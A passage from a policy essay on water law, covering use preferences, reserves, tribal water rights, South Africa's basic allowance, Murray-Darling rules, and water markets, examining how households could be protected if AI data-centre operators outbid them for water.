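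It is harder to decide whether households or their towns should pay. The mill in Montpelier did nothing to cause the city's shortage, and if the whole city benefits from the mill's water, its residents can share the cost. Having to pay also gives a city a reason to fix leaks first and to look for a seller who can easily do without the water. Without payment, the loss falls on whoever happens to be next in line, as it did on the Texas irrigators.

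Having to pay for the water also exposes the town to the market price, which the preference was supposed to prevent. The owners can't refuse to sell, but the richest bidders still determine what the town pays. Once AI operators had pushed the price to 20 dollars a cubic metre, the valley's monthly 600,000 cubic metres cost 12 million dollars.

Nebraska limits this problem when a preferred user takes water from a power company: under *Neb. Rev. Stat. § 70-669*, the compensation cannot exceed the cost of replacing the lost electricity. A similar limit could apply to data centres. Suppose the town takes its water from operators that could switch to air cooling at an extra cost of 8 dollars per cubic metre of water given up. The town would then pay 4.8 million dollars a month, even if other operators were bidding 20 dollars or more per cubic metre.

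A state could also attach the preference to new rights. An operator that accepted a permit on the condition that households come first in a drought could hardly complain that the state had taken its property, and it could allow for the risk when deciding what to build. California once issued a permit to store and use water for power on the condition that this use not interfere with later farm or municipal uses, and its Supreme Court upheld the condition in 1934. Conditions in contracts have worked too. In *O'Neill v. United States* (1995), a customer of a federal water project received half the contracted amount after Congress set water aside for salmon and other wildlife. A court held that the government owed nothing because the contract excused it from liability for shortages.

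This approach suits AI operators better than it suited nineteenth-century mills and farms, because many data centres have not been built yet. It would not bind an operator that bought an old right with no such condition. In North Dakota, however, Beck reports that the holder of a water permit can change its purpose only to one that ranks higher on the state's list, and industry ranks below irrigation. An operator could therefore buy the 1890 farm's right but could not use the water for industrial cooling. A city could buy the same right, since municipal use ranks above irrigation, and might then supply the data centre through its own pipes.

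## Setting a quantity aside before others are served

A reserve is a quantity that the law sets aside for a purpose or a group before anyone else can apply or bid for the rest. A use preference, by contrast, puts household water first, often without a set amount, and matters only during a shortage.

In the drought example, households needed 12 units and the river fell from 120 units to 80. Under a preference, the state may already have granted rights to all 120 units, so officials have to take the 12 from somebody who holds a right to them. Under a reserve, the state grants rights to only 108 units. Other users still go short in the drought, but the households' 12 units never belonged to them, so the state owes them no compensation. With a reserve, the city of Montpelier, Idaho, would not have had to pay a flour mill for its creek. The state must create the reserve before users have claimed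 the whole river, because after that it would have to take the 12 units from them.

### Water reserved for tribes

The best-known reserves in American water law belong to Native American tribes. In 1888 the Gros Ventre and Assiniboine tribes gave up most of a much larger territory in Montana and kept the Fort Belknap reservation, with the Milk River as its northern boundary. The agreement did not mention reserving water. Settlers then bought land upstream, posted notices under Montana law, and diverted more than 5,000 miners' inches (about 3.4 cubic metres a second). They said the reservation was using only a small pump when they started.

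The settlers had a good case by date of first use, and they also had the argument that had won in *Coffin*. They had spent many thousands of dollars on dams and ditches, and they said communities of thousands of people would break up if they lost the river.

The Supreme Court ruled against them in *Winters v. United States* (1908, reproduced by FindLaw). The reservation's land was dry and nearly worthless without irrigation, and the agreement was meant to get the tribes to settle and farm it. The court did not believe that the tribes had accepted a smaller territory and also given up "the waters which made it valuable or adequate." Judges had to read ambiguous agreements with a tribe from the tribe's point of view. The court therefore found that the agreement had implicitly reserved water, and it upheld an order protecting 5,000 miners' inches for the reservation.

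A tribe's reserved water right dates from the creation of its reservation. It therefore outranks later users even if they use the water before the tribe does, as a legal report in the University of Utah's collections explains. The tribe does not lose the right by leaving the water unused. This addresses a weakness of ordinary seniority, which rewards whoever can file and build fastest. If a government reserved water for a small town in 2026, the town could take fifty years to use it all and still rank ahead of every data centre built in the meantime.

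*Winters* did not establish how much water other reservations should have. In *Arizona v. California* (1963), the Supreme Court adopted a measure called practicably irrigable acreage for five tribes on the lower Colorado River, according to the University of Colorado's *The status of tribal water rights*. Each tribe gets enough water to irrigate all the reservation land it could practicably farm. The water counts against the share of the state where the tribe uses it, so a larger tribal right leaves less for others in that state.

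Suppose a reservation has 5,000 residents and 10,000 acres that it could irrigate, and an acre of crops needs 6 acre-feet of water a year. Its right would be 60,000 acre-feet a year. If the court had instead allowed 100 litres a day for each resident, the right would be 148 acre-feet a year, about 400 times less. The larger right gives residents a way to earn a living as well as water to drink, which would matter a great deal if wages collapsed. But the right depends on the land, so a reservation with the same number of people on steep, rocky ground would get far less.

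### Rights without pipes

The tribes of the Colorado River are among the largest holders of legal rights to its water. Ten of them hold rights to more than 2.8 million acre-feet a year, according to a study they carried out with the Bureau of Reclamation (2018). That is as much as Arizona's normal share. The Colorado River Water Users Association puts their rights at roughly 20% of the river's main flow, and many of these rights are senior to other uses.

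Western Water's *As Shortages Loom in the Colorado River Basin* reports that some tribes do not use their full right to water and that others have unsettled claims. The Bureau acknowledges in its *Colorado River Basin Ten Tribes Partnership Tribal Water Study* that other people now use some of the tribes' water. The Colorado River Indian Tribes, whose reservation lies along the lower river, have recently set up a farming company to make fuller use of their right, more than sixty years after *Arizona v. California*.

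An unused right can still have value in negotiations. The Colorado River Indian Tribes and the Gila River tribe each agreed to leave 50,000 acre-feet of water a year in Lake Mead for three years. The Colorado River Research Group credits the tribes with doing much to make Arizona's part in a 2019 drought plan possible.

Setting water aside is not much help to a household with no tap. On the Navajo Reservation, 30% of households lack running water, according to the University of Arizona's *Supreme Court rules the US is not required to ensure access*. Navajo Nation members use about 7 gallons (26 litres) of water a day, while the average American uses 80 to 100. Hauled water can cost 20 times as much as water in neighbouring communities.

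The Navajo Nation had been asking the federal government since the 1950s to define its water rights. It eventually sued for an order requiring the government to assess its water needs and plan how to meet them, which might have led to pipelines, pumps and wells. In *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the tribe's 1868 treaty had reserved the water the reservation needed, but that the government had no duty to take active steps to secure it. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in his dissent that the Navajo Nation had never made the request the majority rejected, The Hill reported.

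The treaty can therefore stop other people from taking the tribe's water, but it does not oblige anyone to deliver that water to homes. The same problem could arise in an AI economy. In the valley with 60,000 households, a reserve of 600,000 cubic metres a month would stop AI operators from taking the households' water, but someone would still have to pay for the pumps. The state could use the 8 million dollars a month it earns from selling the rest of the river, but only if the law provided for it.

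### South Africa's 25 litres

South Africa's National Water Act of 1998 created a national reserve made up of the water people need for basic purposes and the water needed to keep river ecosystems alive. Officials must provide for both before they license water for farms, mines or factories. The human part covers everyone who relies on a river now or will in the reasonably near future.

The Act protects water in the river. A separate law, the Water Services Act of 1997, deals with getting it to people, and its regulations set a minimum of 25 litres per person per day, or 6,000 litres per household per month. The water must be available within 200 metres of the home, and nobody should go without it for more than seven full days a year.

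Five residents of Phiri, a poor part of Soweto, challenged the way Johannesburg applied this minimum. The city gave every account holder 6,000 litres a month free. Most homes in Phiri had a prepaid meter, which shut off the water when the free amount ran out until the resident bought credit. The residents argued that the constitution's right of access to "sufficient" water meant 50 litres per person per day.

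A High Court judge agreed with them. According to the Mail & Guardian, the judge said that 25 litres was not enough for people who were "poor, uneducated, elderly, sick", and that giving more would not strain the city much, especially if it stopped giving free water to the rich. An appeal court set the amount at 42 litres. In *Mazibuko v. City of Johannesburg*, the Constitutional Court set both rulings aside and refused to name a figure.

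O'Regan (2009), who wrote the judgment, gave two main reasons. First, the constitution requires the state to take reasonable steps towards the right over time, within its available resources, so nobody can demand a given quantity at once. Second, elected governments are better placed than judges to choose the quantity. The experts in the case had given many different answers, partly because people's needs depend on how they get their water and what they use it for, so that a house with flush toilets needs more than one with a pit latrine.

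How generous the city's allowance was depended on how many people shared it. The table assumes a 30-day month. The last column includes an extra 4,000 litres a month that the city began giving registered poor households in 2007.

| People sharing one connection | Litres each per day, basic allowance | Litres each per day, with the extra allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (average household in the city) | 63 | 104 |
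| 4 | 50 | 83 |
| 8.8 (average plot in Phiri) | 23 | 38 |
| 20 (Lindiwe Mazibuko's plot) | 10 | 17 |

The city's average household got more water than the residents asked for, while people on an average plot in Phiri got less than the national minimum of 25 litres each. The city said it could not track how many people lived on each plot because they moved so often, and the court accepted this. Raising the allowance for everyone would have been expensive and helped small households most. The extra allowance was better targeted, but people had to register as poor to get it. By January 2007, only 118,000 households had registered, out of at least 500,000 that apparently qualified.

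O'Regan's reasons are strong where a poor state has millions of people to connect. About 12 million South Africans lacked adequate water in 1994. By the end of 2006, 8 million still did, including 3.3 million with no basic supply. A court order for 50 litres in Phiri could have delayed the first water connection for people elsewhere.

They are weaker where the danger is a rich competitor for the same water. A duty to act reasonably lets the government judge how much water people need, and a government that depended on taxes from AI operators might decide they need very little. People can also check whether they are getting 50 litres more easily than whether a policy is reasonable, though the lawsuit did force Johannesburg to explain its policy in detail. The city also approved the extra allowance five months after the residents sued, and O'Regan thought the case might have prompted it.

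### Keeping the Murray running

Australia does put numbers on its reserve. The Murray-Darling Basin covers much of the country's south-east, and its rules on "critical human water needs" followed the Millennium Drought of the 2000s, according to the Government of South Australia's *Water sharing under the Murray-Darling Basin Agreement*. In the Basin Plan, the Australian Government (2012) put the critical needs of communities that depend on the River Murray at 61 gigalitres a year in New South Wales, 77 in Victoria and 204 in South Australia, or 342 in all. (A gigalitre is a billion litres.)

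If only 342 gigalitres were sent down the river, much of it would evaporate or soak away before it arrived. The plan therefore requires another 1,596 gigalitres of "conveyance water" to keep the river running. This brings the full reserve to 1,938 gigalitres, more than four-fifths of which never reaches a tap. If a government reserved only the water people drink and wash in, that water would not reach them in a bad year.

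Past droughts have been bad enough for this to matter. The lowest inflow the plan relies on is 980 gigalitres a year, about 620 less than the conveyance water alone. To help cover the gap, managers must store 225 gigalitres by the end of each year. The first water to enter the system goes towards running the river that year and building this reserve. The states divide the rest, and each must set aside its own drinking water from its share.

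Three tiers of rules tell managers when to change course:

| Tier | When it applies |
|---|---|
| 1 | Normal conditions |
| 2 | A worst-case forecast shows too little conveyance water for the rest of this year, or too little to put 225 gigalitres in store for the next |
| 3 | In extreme conditions, a worst-case forecast shows that a state's critical needs, or the conveyance water, cannot be met even with emergency measures; or the water has become too salty or polluted for towns to use |

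In Tier 3, a council of ministers decides whether anyone may have water for other purposes. The tiers depend on forecasts, so managers can act while there is still water in the dams. A senior user in Colorado, by contrast, makes a call when the ditch is already running low.

The protection has gaps. South Australia can store drinking water in upstream dams for a future drought, but the other states agreed to this only on condition that it not reduce their own supplies. When the dams overflow, South Australia's stored water is lost first. The River Murray Commissioner's *Basin Plan Review Submission* (2026) points out that this includes water for critical human needs, which is the highest priority by law.

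A larger gap is that the numbers and tiers apply only to the River Murray system. New South Wales and Queensland make their own arrangements for the Darling-Barka River and its tributaries in the north. The Commissioner, who has worked as a water lawyer, describes mothers in the basin who could not get safe river water to bathe their children. The Commissioner also says poor management has hurt communities including Walgett and Wilcannia, two northern towns with large Indigenous populations. The Wentworth Group's *Blueprint for the next Murray Darling Basin plan* (2026) reports that many communities in the basin still lack enough safe drinking water, after governments spent more than 13 billion Australian dollars over 13 years. The current plan is under its first full review.

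A reserve that is too small can also lead managers to draw on others. In early 2023, during a mass fish kill at Menindee on the lower Darling, New South Wales quickly used up a 30-gigalitre reserve meant for water quality. Managers then used 88 gigalitres that the federal government had acquired for wetlands and wildlife.

AI operators might find the definition of critical needs more useful than any of these gaps. *Murray-Darling Basin*, by the law firm Clayton Utz, quotes it as covering "core human consumption" and also uses whose loss would cause very high "social, economic or national security costs". South Australia's 204 gigalitres would give 100 litres a day to 5.6 million people, about three times the state's population, so the figure must allow for much more than drinking and washing. If the banks, hospitals and armed forces of 2050 run on AI, an operator could plausibly argue that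 shutting down its data centre would have a national security cost. The data centre would then draw on the water reserved for people. A definition limited to drinking, cooking and washing would prevent this.

### How large a reserve people would need

International law does not specify how much water to set aside. In General Comment 15 (2002), a United Nations committee interpreted the rights to an adequate standard of living and to health as including a right to water. The comment says that governments should put personal and household uses first when they allocate water, but it gives no number of litres. It also gives priority to the water needed to prevent starvation, which is a much larger amount.

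When California's State Water Board orders users to stop taking water in a drought, its 2021 emergency rules still allow people with no other supply a fairly generous amount, up to 55 gallons (208 litres) per person per day for indoor household use, however junior their water right. This is an exemption from the order rather than a reserve, because nobody sets the water aside beforehand. Like Iowa's emergency list, the rules also protect water for power stations essential to the grid.

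At 100 litres a day, one person uses 36.5 cubic metres a year, and 8.2 billion people use 299 cubic kilometres. The world withdraws roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres a year from rivers, lakes and aquifers, so reserving this household water would take about 7.5% of withdrawals. Agriculture uses about 70%, or 2,800 cubic kilometres. The last two rows below add some or all of agriculture's water to the household reserve.

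| Reserve for everyone on Earth | Cubic kilometres a year | Share of world withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| 25 litres a day (South Africa's minimum) | 75 | 2% |
| 50 litres a day (the claim in *Mazibuko*) | 150 | 4% |
| 100 litres a day | 299 | 7.5% |
| 208 litres a day (California's drought rule) | 623 | 16% |
| 100 litres a day and half of present farm use | 1,699 | 42% |
| 100 litres a day and all present farm use | 3,099 | 77% |

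The choice between 25 litres and 100 matters a great deal to a family but hardly changes the world total. Including water for food raises that total tenfold. Farms could manage with less water than they use now, since some grow cotton or animal feed and many irrigate wastefully, but even at half of present use, food would be by far the largest part of the reserve.

Even these figures leave out rain. Growing one person's food takes very roughly 3,000 litres of water a day, or about 9,000 cubic kilometres a year for everyone, more than twice what the world withdraws from rivers, lakes and aquifers. Most of this water falls on fields as rain, and nobody can reserve the rain without also reserving the fields. A government that wanted to guarantee food would have to protect both farmland and rivers from AI operators.

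The world has plenty of water for drinking and washing alone, and even the highest projection for direct use by data centres in the United States in 2030 is only about 0.4 cubic kilometres. The world total mainly shows that most places have enough water for the reserve. A particular valley may still run short, because it depends on the water available locally. In the valley with 60,000 households, reserving 10 cubic metres a month for each household takes 60% of all the water. Each household's share works out to about 104 litres a day per person if households are as large as Johannesburg's.

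### Who sets the number

Judges based the tribes' reserves on irrigable land, a South African minister chose 25 litres, and Australian officials worked from records of past droughts. A minister can raise the number when people need more, but can also lower it. Writing the number into a constitution makes it harder to cut, but also harder to raise if it proves too low.

A minimum can easily turn into a maximum. Johannesburg offered some households a cheaper service, a yard tap with its flow restricted to at most 6,000 litres a month. The courts may reinforce this. O'Regan wrote that a city which meets the national minimum will usually have acted reasonably, since it should first extend that minimum to everyone who lacks it. She doubted that stopping at the minimum would automatically be reasonable for a city that could easily afford to supply more, but left the question for another case.

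The market can have the same effect even if no one restricts a tap. Suppose the valley reserves only 25 litres per person per day, which is 2.4 cubic metres a month for a household of average size, and AI operators bid the price of the rest up to 20 dollars per cubic metre. A household with 50 dollars to spare can buy another 2.5 cubic metres, for a total of 4.9, about half of what it needs. A poorer neighbour has to live on the 2.4. The size of the reserve hardly mattered while water was cheap, because everyone could afford to buy more.

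By then, raising the reserve would be expensive. If the operators hold permanent rights to everything outside it, giving all 60,000 households their 10 cubic metres means buying back 456,000 cubic metres a month, for about 9 million dollars. It is much cheaper to start with a large reserve and reduce it later if people turn out to need less.

A large reserve could be wasteful, because the households may not need all of it for decades. The valley could let operators use the spare water in the meantime, much as other people on the Colorado River use water that belongs to tribes. But those users build farms and suburbs that depend on the water, and a tribe that later claims it has to take it away from them. An operator with a 20-billion-dollar data centre would fight harder than most to keep the water.

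## Whether protected claims can be sold

Seniority, use preferences and reserves stop a rich newcomer from pushing ahead of an existing holder, but they do not stop the holder from selling. Buyers find high-ranking claims more attractive because a right that still delivers water in a drought is worth more. Whether these rules would protect people from AI operators therefore depends partly on what holders may sell, to whom, and who else must agree.

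### What a buyer acquires

A riparian right is attached to a piece of land, and under the strict version of the rule the owner may use the water only on that land. A distant city therefore cannot buy the water alone, but a data centre operator can get the right to use it by buying the riverside field and building there.

Under prior appropriation, most western states let owners sell a water right without the land, and the buyer keeps the priority date. But a buyer who wants to use the water in a new place or for a new purpose usually needs approval, and must show that the change will not injure other water right holders, including those with junior rights.

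Suppose a farm diverts 60 units of water. Its crops use up 36, and the other 24 soak back into the river, where a second farm downstream relies on them. If an AI operator bought the right and evaporated all 60 units to cool servers, the second farm would lose its supply. Officials would therefore let the operator take only the 36 units the crops used up. The rule against injury also stopped Montpelier from moving its irrigation shares upstream of the flour mill.

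The rule applies to public agencies too. In their *Petition for Approval of Long-Term Conserved Water Transfer Agreement*, Imperial Irrigation District and San Diego County Water Authority asked California's water board to let Imperial, a desert farming district, send water to a distant city.

The rule protects only people who hold water rights. If the first farm stops growing crops, its workers lose their jobs and the local tractor dealer loses a customer, but they usually can't object to the transfer on that ground. Most people in an AI economy would be in the same position, because their suppliers hold the water rights and they hold none.

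### Consent, compensation and a ban on sale

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes three ways the law can protect a claim. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the claim must get the holder's consent and pay the holder's price. Under a liability rule, they can take it without consent if they pay a price that a court or official sets. If the claim is inalienable, the holder may not sell it.

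A claim can have different protection against different parties. Montpelier's mill could refuse to sell to a rival mill, but the city could take the mill's water and pay compensation. Similarly, a household might be free to sell or refuse to sell its water to a neighbour, but be barred from selling it to an AI operator.

Requiring consent can change who ends up with the water, even when sale is legal. In the auction, the household could bid only 50 dollars for water worth 1,000 units of benefit to it, because each dollar it gave up was worth 20 units. Suppose it owned the water instead. If the first 30 dollars it received were worth 20 units each and every later dollar were worth 5, it would need 110 dollars to make up for losing the water. The firm would pay at most 80, so it would cool its computers with air. But an operator willing to pay 200 could still buy the water, and a household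 in debt might accept much less.

Calabresi and Melamed gave several reasons why a society might ban a sale. A landowner who sells to a polluter harms the neighbours. The neighbours could pay the owner not to sell, but when there are many of them, each would rather let the others pay. People may also want to bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Or lawmakers may think they know better than the owner.

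The first reason applies well to water, since a farm's neighbours depend on its canal, its business and its taxes. The others are harder to apply to a family that has thought carefully about an offer and wants to accept. A ban leaves such a family with a valuable claim it cannot sell, which could cause serious hardship if wages have collapsed.

### Owens Valley and Crowley County

Los Angeles took water from the Owens Valley mostly by buying it. Fred Eaton, a former mayor, began buying land and water rights there in the early 1900s, and many sellers assumed the water was for a federal irrigation project. The city opened a 233-mile aqueduct in 1913 and bought much more land in the 1920s. By the early 1930s it owned about 95% of the valley's farmland and 85% of the property in its towns.

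*Owens Valley Revisited* (Libecap 2007) found that farmers who sold their land generally received more than it would have earned from farming, though Los Angeles gained far more than they did. Some farmers formed pools to bargain together and held out for higher prices. Shopkeepers had no water to sell and lost their customers, and the city eventually bought many of them out as well. Angry residents dynamited the aqueduct several times.

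Other damage took decades to appear. The diversions dried up Owens Lake in the 1920s, and its bed became one of the country's worst sources of dust. Los Angeles has since spent more than $2 billion controlling it. Neither side accounted for the dust in the original price, and many of the people who breathed it were born after the sales.

Farmers in Crowley County, Colorado, irrigated more than 50,000 acres in the early 1970s. Colorado Springs, Pueblo, Aurora and others then bought most of the water, and the irrigated area fell to roughly 5,000 acres. Weeds and blowing dust took over many of the dry fields, and the county lost much of its tax base. Some of this decline would have happened anyway, because the local sugar factory had already closed. The closure also helps explain why so many farmers wanted to sell.

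Each sale also puts pressure on the remaining farmers to sell. Suppose 50 farms split the 100,000 dollars a year it costs to maintain a shared canal, and each earns 30,000 dollars before paying its share. Each pays 2,000. If 40 of them sell their water and leave, the other ten must pay 10,000 each, a third of their income. A farmer who wanted all 50 to stay might still hurry to sell before the others did. Every sale would be voluntary, but the last few sellers would have much worse options than the first. An AI operator could take advantage of this by buying a few farms at a high price and waiting for the others to sell.

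### Trade in Chile

Chile went further than the American states. Its 1981 water code made water rights private, permanent and separate from land. The state gave out new rights for free, and holders did not have to use the water or say what it was for. They could sell their rights with little official review.

Trade brought some of the expected benefits. The economists Robert Hearne and William Easter studied sales in two northern valleys in the 1990s and found that both buyers and sellers gained as water moved to profitable crops and expanding towns. The city of La Serena bought rights from farmers instead of helping to pay for a new dam. In most of the country, though, sales were rare. One electricity company, Endesa, obtained about 80% of the rights to use water for power and return it to the river. It acquired most of them from the state, so a ban on sales would have done little to prevent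 this.

Rural households in some dry areas ran short of water. In Petorca, a province north of Santiago, large avocado farms kept irrigating during a long drought while many residents depended on deliveries by truck. The official ration was as little as 50 litres per person per day. By one count in 2019, nearly half of rural Chileans had no formal supply of drinking water. Trade did not cause all of these shortages, since the national figure includes scattered homes that pipes had never reached, and drought and illegal pumping contributed in Petorca, but the code did not require anyone to serve households first.

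The 2022 reform gave priority to human consumption and sanitation. New rights now generally last at most 30 years and can be renewed. Existing rights remained permanent and tradable, although holders can now lose them by not using them.

### Trade in the Murray-Darling Basin

Australia began separating water rights from land in the 1990s. An irrigator in the Murray-Darling Basin can now sell either an entitlement, which is a lasting share of the water, or an allocation, which is the water that share yields in one year. A rice grower can therefore sell a year's water to an orchard during a drought and plant rice again when the rain returns.

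During the Millennium Drought, rice growers sold large amounts of water to orchards and vineyards, which would otherwise have lost plants that take years to replace. Australia's National Water Commission estimated that trade in the southern basin added 220 million Australian dollars to the country's output in 2008–09. That was only about 0.02% of national output, but it went to a farming region in a bad year.

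At the worst of the drought, allocations sold for more than 1,000 Australian dollars a megalitre, or 1 dollar per cubic metre, which was ruinous for rice growers. At that price, a household's monthly 10 cubic metres would have cost 10 dollars, which most households could have paid even if the law had not set aside drinking water for them. Murray irrigators competed for water with other farms, and the market has not been tested by bidders willing to pay 20 dollars per cubic metre.

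Some of the states were cautious about letting water leave irrigation districts. Victoria at first limited permanent sales out of a district to 4% of its water a year, and let people without land hold only 10% of the total, though it later dropped both limits. The 4% limit slowed the kind of collapse that happened in Crowley County, but it also delayed sales by farmers who wanted to retire or pay off debts.

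Poor holders sometimes lost their rights. Hartwig, Jackson and Osborne (2020), in *Trends in Aboriginal water ownership in New South Wales*, found that Aboriginal organisations in that state's part of the basin lost at least 17% of their water holdings between 2009 and 2018. This left them with about 0.2% of the available surface water, although Aboriginal people made up about 9% of the population there. Some organisations had gone into liquidation, and the people they were meant to serve had little say over what happened to the water.

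### Investors and concentrated ownership

American water markets are still small. In the states where they are most active, about 3% of the water is traded, according to *Water Flowing Down Wall Street* (Casado Pérez, 2025). In the past, sellers were mostly farmers, and buyers were mostly cities or farmers with orchards to keep alive. Casado Pérez describes newer buyers, such as hedge funds and pension funds, that want to profit when water becomes scarcer and more expensive. For example, Harvard University bought California vineyards worth an estimated $305 million, mainly for the groundwater rights.

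Water law traditionally discouraged speculation by requiring holders to put their water to beneficial use. A fund can get around this by buying the farm along with its water rights and continuing to grow crops until the price rises. Casado Pérez argues that speculation can raise prices and concentrate ownership, which may give a few large holders power over consumers and even governments. The proposed remedies include giving local communities a role in sales, applying competition law more strictly, and capping the amount of water any one owner can hold.

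The requirement to use the water would do even less to stop an AI operator, because the operator has a real use for it. A cap on holdings would be more effective, provided officials could tell who was behind each purchase. Otherwise, an operator could split its purchases among many companies, each holding less than the cap. A limit on sales out of a community or a category of use would also limit the total water that goes to AI, which a cap on holdings would not do if there were many separate operators.

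### The Imperial Valley lawsuit

California's Imperial Valley has such a limit, and a data-centre developer is asking a court to remove it. The Imperial Irrigation District, a public agency, has a right to 3.1 million acre-feet of Colorado River water a year and delivers about 97% of its supply to farms. The district holds the water rights in trust, and landowners have a right to receive water service from it.

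Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing wants to build a 330-megawatt data centre beside a residential neighbourhood. Its head, Sebastian Rucci, originally planned to cool it with treated wastewater from two nearby cities, but both withdrew from talks in late 2025. In February 2026 his law firm's website still said the project "does not touch a single drop of the Colorado River", according to Bot Mutiny's *Imperial County Judge Halts Proposed AI Data Center, Orders Full Environmental Review* (2026). The company asked the district for river water in April and sued after the district refused in May.

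Press accounts differ on how much water the company wants. Suzuki (2026), in *Imperial Valley data center developer files lawsuit seeking access to Colorado River*, gave 260 million gallons a year, while TechSpot's *California's largest AI data center is suing for access* (2026) gave 287 million. The larger number is correct, since Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing's *Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate and Declaratory Relief* says the company applied for 880 acre-feet a year (287 million gallons, or about 1.1 million cubic metres). The smaller number may come from the water use of a 160-acre farm next to the site. The company controls the farm and has offered to stop irrigating it. Over the past ten years the farm has used an average of 803.7 acre-feet (262 million gallons) a year.

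Moving the farm's water to the data centre would put some new demand on the river, although the company says it would put none. The farm's average water use is about 76 acre-feet short of what the data centre needs. The company would make up the difference with water from two small industrial plots, the larger of which has been out of service. If the data centre evaporated the farm's water, any of it that now drains into the Salton Sea, a shrinking lake in the valley, would also stop reaching the lake.

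Most of the legal argument is about who may combine or transfer water. According to Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, a farmer can group several fields into a "farm unit" and use one field's water on another, even one miles away, but an industrial user cannot. A farmer with spare water can also choose who receives it, but only among users in the same category, so the water can go to another farm but not to a data centre. The company argues that this conflicts with a state law under which any landowner may assign a share of water "for use within the district". If the court strikes down the restriction, the company has arranged to take over the water of two more plots, which were due 561.7 acre-feet in 2026.

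The district's rule protects the valley's farms from being outbid, but it limits what individual farmers can earn by selling their water. If another farm can earn 30,000 dollars a year from the water, it will not pay much more than that to use it, while a data centre might pay several times as much. Critics quoted by TechSpot fear that allowing sales to data centres would encourage more farmers to sell water instead of growing crops.

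High charges alone would not deter the data centre. The company says farmers pay 20 dollars an acre-foot, existing industrial users pay 85, and new ones could pay up to 1,109. Even if the top rate applied to all 880 acre-feet, the bill would be about 976,000 dollars a year, or roughly 0.01% of the project's 10-billion-dollar cost. The company is still challenging the fees, arguing that the district never studied what the service costs.

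The company also relies on a case that a farmer brought. Midpage's *Abatti v. Imperial Irrigation Dist* (2020) describes a 2013 plan under which the district supplied farms last, after towns and other non-farm users. The court of appeal held that the district must treat all categories of user equitably, and the company argues that this forbids placing industry behind farms. If courts read the case that broadly, the district might also struggle to put homes ahead of data centres.

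According to Western Water's *Data center water fight heads to Imperial County court* (2026), the district refused to supply the project under a rule that blocks new connections within 300 feet of a city's drinking water, and told the company to apply to the city of Imperial. The city has also refused and is suing to stop the project. The district did not cite a shortage of water. It has set aside up to 25,000 acre-feet a year for new industrial and other non-farm projects, and 18,620 acre-feet of that is still available, enough for 21 data centres of this size.

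In a separate case, a judge ruled in September 2026 that county officials had illegally shielded the project from environmental review, as Suzuki (2026) reported in *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review*. The ruling did not decide whether the company is entitled to the water. Later that month, a court struck down the county's temporary freeze on new data centres because the county had not shown an immediate threat to the public. The county was preparing another freeze, according to Dodd (2026) in *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*.

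Bot Mutiny reported that by mid-October the company planned to ask for a new trial over the environmental ruling and was considering other sites. Its suit for the river water was still pending. So whether Imperial Valley farms may sell water to data centres remains undecided, and an environmental study or a change of site could end the project before a court rules.

The district already lets water leave the valley in another way. According to the company, about 600,000 acre-feet a year goes to cities elsewhere in southern California. KPBS's *Why the Sierra Club is suing to change a deal* (2024) describes a temporary deal under which the district would try to use 750,000 acre-feet less over three years, and it and its farmers could receive more than $600 million. That is about $800 an acre-foot, forty times what farmers pay for the water. The farmers keep their claims, but less water reaches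 the Salton Sea, and the exposed lakebed could release harmful dust.

### Tribal land after 1887

In the United States, the General Allotment Act of 1887 made protected Native American land saleable on a very large scale. Under the act, the federal government divided many reservations into individual plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a family. Owners could not sell for 25 years. After that, they received full title, could sell to anyone and had to pay property tax. The government opened much of the remaining land to settlers.

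Tribal land shrank from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy of dividing it into individual plots. About two-thirds of the lost land went to the government or to settlers, as surplus or under other agreements, without ever being assigned to individual owners, so sales by those owners were not the main cause. The rest, close to 30 million acres, was mostly lost through sales, debts and unpaid taxes after owners or their heirs had received plots.

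Many of those owners had little choice. A 1906 law let officials end the 25-year period early for anyone they considered competent, and they sometimes issued full title to people who had not asked for it. Owners with little cash then owed tax on the land and could lose it if they did not pay. In *Colville Confederated Tribes v. Walton* (1981), a federal appeals court held that a non-Indian who bought a plot could acquire a share of the reservation's reserved water along with the land.

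A government might give every family an equal, saleable claim to water and still see most of the claims end up with AI operators within a generation, partly because of taxes and debt. The risk would be greater if it taxed the claims at the price operators would pay. Making families wait 25 years before they could sell would only postpone this.

Banning sales caused a different problem, because plots that stayed under federal protection passed to more and more heirs, who usually owned them jointly. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the Supreme Court described a 40-acre plot with 439 owners. It earned 1,080 dollars a year in rent, far less than it cost to administer, and the owner with the smallest share was due one cent every 177 years. Personal water claims that heirs could inherit but not sell might become equally impractical, which is another reason to let a town or tribe hold the claim.

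### A family with a generous offer

Suppose a family owns a right to 120,000 cubic metres of water a year and earns 30,000 dollars a year by farming with it. An AI operator offers 900,000 dollars for the right, which equals thirty years of that income. If the family invests the money at 4% above inflation, it will receive 36,000 dollars a year without working or spending the original sum.

The offer looks generous, but the family also has to consider what the water might earn later. Suppose the operator would alternatively rent the water for 33,000 dollars a year. The value of keeping the right and renting it out forever is

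value = yearly rent ÷ (return on other investments − growth in rent)

with both rates measured above inflation. If the rent never grows, the right is worth 33,000 ÷ 0.04, or 825,000 dollars, and the family should accept. If the rent grows by 1% a year, the right is worth 1.1 million. At 3% it is worth 3.3 million, and the operator is offering little more than a quarter of its value.

An AI boom might also raise the return on other investments. If that return were 10% and the rent grew by 3%, the right would be worth only about 471,000 dollars, and the family would gain a lot by selling it and buying shares. The better choice depends on whether water rents grow nearly as fast as investments do, and an AI operator would probably be better than a family at forecasting both.

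Even a good price may not help the descendants. If the family spends 60,000 dollars a year instead of 36,000, the money will run out in about 23 years. Someone born in the thirtieth year would inherit neither the water nor the money, and would have had no say in the sale or the spending.

The table compares four rules, assuming that the family farms with its water or rents it out if it does not sell. Under the third rule, the neighbours must approve the sale and receive 10% of the price. The later figures assume that the rent has grown 3% a year, farm income has not changed, and nobody has spent the proceeds of a sale.

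| Rule | Income now | Income after 37 years | Does the family still have the right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free sale | $36,000 | $36,000 | No |
| Lease only | $33,000 | $99,000 | Yes |
| Neighbours' consent, given | $32,400 | $32,400 | No |
| Neighbours' consent, refused | $30,000 | $30,000 | Yes |
| No sale or lease | $30,000 | $30,000 | Yes |

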